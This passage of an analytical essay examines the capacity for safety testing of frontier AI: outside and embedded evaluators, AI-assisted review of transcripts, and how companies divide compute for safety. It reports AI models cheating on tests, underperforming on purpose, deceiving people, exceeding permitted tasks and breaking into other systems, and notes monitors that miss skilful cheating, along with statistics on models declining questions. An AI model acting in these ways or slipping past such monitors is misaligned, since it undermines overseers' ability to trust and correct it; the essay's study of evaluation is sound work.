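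Demand will rise further because an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. The auditors will need people who understand frontier models, and AI companies can pay them far more than a non-profit can.

Most testers specialise by hazard. SecureBio works on biological risks, Irregular on cyberattacks and Apollo Research on deception, so spare capacity at Irregular doesn't help a developer that needs a model tested for biological risks. UK AISI covers several hazards and can move money between them, but that doesn't give its virologists the skills to test for cyberattacks.

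Outside testers also have to protect what developers give them. In May 2026 hackers attacked METR's systems for some time, using AI agents to look for weaknesses and trying to trick staff into giving up passwords. METR (2026) thinks they wanted money and may have been after access to frontier models, but believes they saw nothing sensitive. A new testing group that wants to work on unreleased models would have to pay for defences against such attacks before running any tests.

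### Testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards for the exercise. On one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes.

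The tests moved from one company to its rival within weeks, but the skill of interpreting them was harder to transfer. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, because each company had more access to its own models and knew them much better. A solver that works best with Claude may work poorly with o3. The exercise also covered only models already available to the public, so neither company had to show a competitor anything secret. At about the same time, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms, though it said it would still allow safety tests.

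Government institutes have avoided needing permission by testing models that anyone can download. In 2024 the US, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise on AI agents covered several languages, which suits a group of countries because a tester in Nairobi, for example, can judge an answer in Kiswahili without translating it.

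Two institutes that run the same test on the same model mostly learn whether their methods agree. This is useful but takes staff time that could have gone to a second model. Dividing the work saves time only if each institute accepts the other's results. UK AISI has continued to make such agreements, announcing closer cooperation with Australia in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June.

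### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. The evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Under a pacing agreement, they would also verify that the company has slowed down. This would involve checking logs of chip-hours for signs of research relabelled as something else, an auditing skill that people who are good at testing models may have to learn.

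Six METR staff received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. SecureBio, which started later, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

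Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that METR's access is meant to let outsiders judge evidence that the company can't publish. The trust involved is what Williamson calls a specific asset, which loses value when moved to another use or partner. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for a year before it got this access, and that history is worth much less at a company that has never worked with METR.

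OpenAI agreed terms with four assessors in November. The table lists these agreements alongside some earlier work by METR. Its sources are thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and METR's own lists.

| Assessor | Subject | People and time |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents | one person, three weeks |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | two people, three weeks |
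| METR | misaligned agents inside four companies | a one-month assessment window |
| METR | embedded at Anthropic | six people, ongoing |
| Apollo Research | whether OpenAI's models could work against the company unnoticed | six people, four months |
| Transluce | quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks, then perhaps eight more |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed four companies, came out in May 2026, two months after the assessment window closed. One person found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, so small teams can accomplish a lot when they have access, but they can't cover everything. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adding that large banks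 get whole teams of resident examiners.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Anthropic's with METR. The assessors can't access OpenAI's internal chat, can talk only to certain people, and are not checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called this a retreat from a promise by Sam Altman. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. If employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, the evaluators will learn less from the access they have formally been given.

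The companies also worry that an evaluator might carry secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in talks during autumn 2026 they discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Under such a contractual restriction, six evaluators at each of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would have to be 24 different people, and nobody could directly compare how two companies handle the same danger.

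Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from safety testing. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Other evaluators can't check METR's reasoning from the published version or save time by building on it.

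Money could fix some of this shortage, but it brings conflicts of interest, because the organisations with the most money and staff to spare often have other business to protect. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, far more than METR has raised. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire, which is studying the internals of OpenAI's models, reportedly turned down a takeover offer from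 OpenAI worth more than $5 billion.

Amodei now wants a law to require embedded evaluators, and makes this one of five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Such a law could settle who pays and what evaluators may publish, so that each new evaluator would not have to negotiate these terms with each company.

### Letting AI do the testing

If AI could do most of the testing, a developer could turn spare chips into testing capacity, and the shortage of experts would matter much less. Existing tools give some reason to expect this. Anthropic's Petri, a free tool from 2025 that runs on Inspect, lets a researcher describe a worrying situation in a few sentences. One model then plays the user and the surrounding software in a conversation with the model under test, and another model scores the conversation. For its release, Anthropic tried 111 such descriptions on 14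 models, which would have taken far longer by hand. AI agents could also write new tasks to replace leaked ones, or act as the defenders that simulated networks lack.

AI can also help with reading. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

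Suppose a tester has 10,000 transcripts, and the model cheated in 100 of them. An AI reviewer that catches 95% of cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs would pass on 95 real cases and 198 false alarms. A person would then have to read 293 transcripts, 97% fewer than without the reviewer. If the tester used the time saved to run a hundred times as many tests, a person would have to read 29,300. The five cases the reviewer missed are a more serious problem, since they might involve the most skilful cheating.

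METR expected to need considerable further work to extend this approach to more capable models. The approach also depends on models writing out their reasoning readably, which future models could stop doing. An AI tester that shares its training with the model it tests may overlook the same things, as Bowkis and colleagues argued about safety research in general.

Even so, I expect automation to remove most of the bottleneck for tests run entirely on a computer. Cyberattacks are the best example, because a program can check whether the attacker got in. Automation would help much less with a trial like Hong and colleagues', where AI could plan the study and analyse the results but could not make the cells grow faster.

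Cheap automated tests would also be easiest to run inside the companies, which have the chips and the unreleased models. Outsiders would then spend less time testing models and more time checking how good the companies' tests are. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are an early example of such checking.

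## What gives way when capacity is short

AI companies could do far more automated safety testing than they do now. How much they will do depends partly on what they drop when chips, staff or time run short. Safety work is easy to drop because customers pay for capable models and a rival may soon release a better one. Some companies have cut it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also held back capable models to make them safer.

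A cut in safety work could be due to a shortage of chips, competition or the preferences of the people in charge. If the cause is a shortage, safety work should recover when more chips arrive. If it is competition, companies should cut safety work most when a rival is close behind. Leaders' preferences would explain why two companies in similar positions act differently.

### When expensive compute makes AI safer

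A shortage of chips usually raises their price. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out how a higher price of compute affects safety when companies race to build a powerful AI system. Each company buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A company with twice its rival's performance wins the race two times in three. The winner gets a prize, but if any company causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every company pays a cost. The two kinds of compute produce

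performance = B × (capability compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 9 is a 90% chance that the company doesn't cause one. A and B measure how productive the company is, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the company spends more on safety.

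If the companies are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely when θ is greater than α/β, and more likely when θ is smaller. When compute costs more, companies buy less of it for both safety and capability. Less safety compute makes their systems more dangerous, but less capability compute makes them weaker and so easier to keep safe. The second effect is larger if performance rises quickly with compute and danger rises quickly with performance.

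Multiplying both kinds of compute by c multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by c^(α − θβ). Suppose two companies each have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, α and β are both ½, and the price of compute rises until each company buys half as much. If θ is 1.5, the odds rise by a factor of 1.19, from 9 to 10.7, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 91.5%. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to 7.6 and the chance to 88.3%. The companies would also divide their compute differently, which makes both effects smaller but doesn't reverse them.

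For two identical companies, the equations also imply that the safety share of compute is higher when the systems are more dangerous, because an extra chip-hour of safety work then does more good. A company that uses a larger share of its compute for safety than another may therefore have more dangerous models.

In this model, racers respond to the price of compute relative to the value of winning. Chip rents rose sharply in 2026, but if the value of winning rose faster, compute became cheaper in relative terms. This would fit the near-fourfold rise in Anthropic's compute spending between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. A shortage that raises prices may do little to slow a race if the same excitement about AI is also raising the value of winning.

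In the model, the effect of cheaper compute also depends on competition. If one company gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can't keep up, and it has room to make its system very safe. A small subsidy can backfire, even when it goes to a company that worries more about disaster, because the rival may do less safety work to keep up.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model on a computer for many parameter values, but did not prove them mathematically. Companies in the model choose only once and the prize is fixed, whereas a real company earns more from a more capable AI model even when it has no rival. The evidence is weakest for θ. For this, they cite a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in which helpful and harmless chatbots improved at similar rates as they grew, which is weak evidence about systems that could cause a disaster.

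### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team called Superalignment, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Gan treats the pledge as a forerunner of the proposals to pace AI.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's total has grown about threefold a year. If the team had received a steady 20% of the 2023 amount, its share of OpenAI's total would have fallen to less than 1% after three years. The share would have been smaller still if OpenAI had meant to spread the 20% over the four years.

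The team does not seem to have received even the promised 20%. One of its two leaders, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI had dissolved the team by then. The company doesn't appear to have published how much compute the team received.

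These accounts come from anonymous sources and a manager who had just quit, so they probably leave out OpenAI's side of some disputes. Still, a chip shortage doesn't explain the broken promise well, because the promised compute was a fixed amount that became easier to spare every year. Leike blamed the company's priorities. Competition probably influenced those priorities, since OpenAI announced GPT-4o that same week, one day before Google's annual developer conference.

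### How Anthropic arrived at 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates the share of the company's research compute that goes to safety, a figure that is less often published. Anthropic also promised to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety took about 6% of the compute for AI research in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out.

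If both figures are right, AI-run research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute. If it used a quarter, safety received 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest. Safety may receive a larger share of AI-run research because a computer can score much of the work that agents do well.

The 6% depends a good deal on what Anthropic counted as safety work. It classed work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the sample week ran from 13 to 20 July and that the figure leaves out compute for safety classifiers, which check Claude's conversations for misuse. In Dean and Larsen's example of an AI company, misuse classifiers use 4% of all compute. If Anthropic's use about as much, counting them would raise the safety share of its total compute from about 4% to about 8%.

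One week is also a short sample. A large training run lowers the safety share while it lasts, so the same company could report quite different figures a month apart even if its priorities hadn't changed.

Anthropic says that compute is an imperfect measure of its effort because some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, for example, the system that reviews finished work flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. With more chips, the system could flag more transcripts, but the reviewers wouldn't have more time to read them.

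A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to explain the 6%. Anthropic's experiments with AI agents as safety researchers cost so little that the company could afford thousands of them a month. The more likely causes seem to be a lack of people and well-defined problems, and a decision to put most researchers on capability work.

Whether 6% is enough depends on how quickly danger grows with capability, which is θ in Jensen's model. With α and β equal and θ at 1.5, a company that used four times as much capability compute would need eight times as much safety compute to stay as safe. If Anthropic's capability compute quadrupled in a year, the safety share of its research compute would have to rise from 6% to about 11%. At θ = 1, the share could stay at 6%.

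No one has published a series of these compute shares that would show a trend. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) instead examines what companies publish, covering 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 from Anthropic and 233 Google DeepMind papers. It uses an AI model to judge from each title whether the work is about safety. The safety share fell steadily at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. But a short post counts the same as a year's work, and Anthropic may just have started writing more about its products. The fall is weak evidence that Anthropic's priorities changed, though it is a reason to want more than one week of compute figures.

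### Google's internal market for chips

Google has a great many chips but can still be short of them. It designs its own TPUs and rents or sells them to other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, while some Google researchers wait for access. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a 2026 Bloomberg article published in the Los Angeles Times, describes several who left to start companies.

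In 2025, Andrew Dai photographed a board game and asked Google's Gemini model who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to build AI that understands images better, but he concluded that Google would not give the project enough compute, so he left to found a startup called Elorian.

Google Brain, then one of Google's two AI labs, used to divide its chips through an internal market. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, and the price rose and fell with demand. Researchers with little compute pooled their credits, and some used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Projects could get chips without approval from senior staff.

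Google merged Brain with the more centrally directed DeepMind in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI. Google still keeps some compute for individual researchers, but Dai says the amount shrinks when the company is training a large model. In 2024 one such training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some researchers abandoned their work. Researchers who want more compute now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might be used in the next Gemini.

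In this case, chips moved easily between uses, and researchers lost out because of it. An internal market protects a researcher whose work managers don't value, since the credits belong to the researcher. In a single pool that managers control, a large training run can take all the chips. Safety research that may take years to pay off is vulnerable in the same way as Dai's project, though none of the researchers in the article says that Google cut safety work in particular.

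Competition seems to be the main cause, because Google changed its system after ChatGPT's success. Leaders' priorities also seem to matter, because Google could find chips when it wanted to. It offered Anna Goldie, a researcher who was planning to leave, more compute to stay. She left anyway, and says that Ricursive Intelligence, the startup she co-founded, has since obtained about as much compute as Google offered. Dai adds that a startup that pays for a year of compute knows it will get it.

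Google says it has a rigorous process for allocating compute to its top priorities, balancing customers' current needs with long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says the company is short of compute in the near term. Google Cloud had more than $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver, nearly double the figure a quarter earlier, so its customers are unlikely to need less compute soon.

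### A video app and shorter safety tests

Products lose their compute too. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its app for generating videos, and pointed to growing demand for its compute. Generating video takes a lot of computing, and the company wanted the chips for other work. A shortage is a good explanation for the closure, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose Sora. Its leaders presumably judged that coding tools and business customers would bring in more money. Nothing suggests that the freed chips went to safety research.

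The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside testers had to look for dangers in new models from several months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Some people the newspaper interviewed also said that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier versions of its models rather than on the versions it released.

OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the released ones. The claim about automation is plausible for tests that run entirely on a computer, but less convincing for tests that need human volunteers, or outside testers who have to learn how an unfamiliar model behaves before they can draw out its full abilities.

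The testers lacked time, which the Financial Times' sources blamed on pressure to release models before rivals did. A shortage of chips can't explain the shorter tests, because most tests use very little compute.

Anthropic faced the same pressure in February 2025 but briefly delayed a release for safety tests. Its safety staff had warned Dario Amodei that people might be able to use the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, says that rivals were also hurrying to release models and that Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

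Anthropic already had a policy for this situation. If a model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make such weapons, the company had to add protections. If it couldn't add them at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release. A rule like that makes it harder for managers to argue against a delay when a deadline is near. But this delay lasted only about a week and the tests went well, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the tests had gone badly and fixing the problem had taken months.

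### A shelved model and a delayed training run

OpenAI gave up much more in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but stopped the rollout after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

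Shelving a finished model frees none of the compute used to train it, so a chip shortage gave OpenAI no reason to shelve this one, and competition gave it a reason to release it. Its leaders' standards are the obvious explanation for the decision, and OpenAI also had commercial reasons. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Another incident could have brought lawsuits and frightened customers, and an agent that goes beyond its task is also a bad product. Jensen and colleagues allow for such commercial incentives in their model, where θ can be negative if customers will only buy a system that is safe as well as capable, such as a self-driving car.

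The cost to OpenAI was also limited. It could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed *pretraining* (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wants to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment with human values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

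Besides delaying the run, Anthropic is moving more than 100 people, including some senior leaders, to alignment, security and monitoring. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work, mainly from the teams that train and serve its models. If safety research needs researchers more than chips, these moves may do more good than a larger share of the compute would.

The six-week delay may do little to slow capability. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues. Final training runs use a small part of a company's research compute, so researchers can keep improving their methods and put six more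 weeks of improvements into the run when it starts. The chips set aside for the run can also do other work in the meantime.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this wait as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A waiting period causes more delay than a single late training run because it applies to every new model, and each model helps to build the next. These delay estimates come from a model of how AI research speeds up, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

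The waiting period gives safety work an advantage that compute shares don't. Safety and security researchers are exempt, so they can use Anthropic's best model for two weeks before capability researchers can. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on techtrenches.dev, points out that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. A log of chip-hours that the company labels itself has the same weakness.

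The post also doubts the training delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. Anthropic's October prospectus had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic released its products on schedule. Its strongest evidence that Anthropic will give something up is Amodei's earlier statement that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so.

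Leaders' priorities explain the training delay better than a shortage or competition does, since Amodei was free to start the run in November. But the delay may have set Anthropic back less than it appeared to, because the company was short of compute and had other valuable uses for chips that weren't busy with pretraining.

Competition can also reward caution. Amodei argues that many people join Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that other companies adopt a practice once they hear they are losing recruits for lacking it. This works best for one of the leading companies, which have the most influence over their rivals but also the most to lose by slowing down.

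WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a group of global indexes, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone the training run again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.
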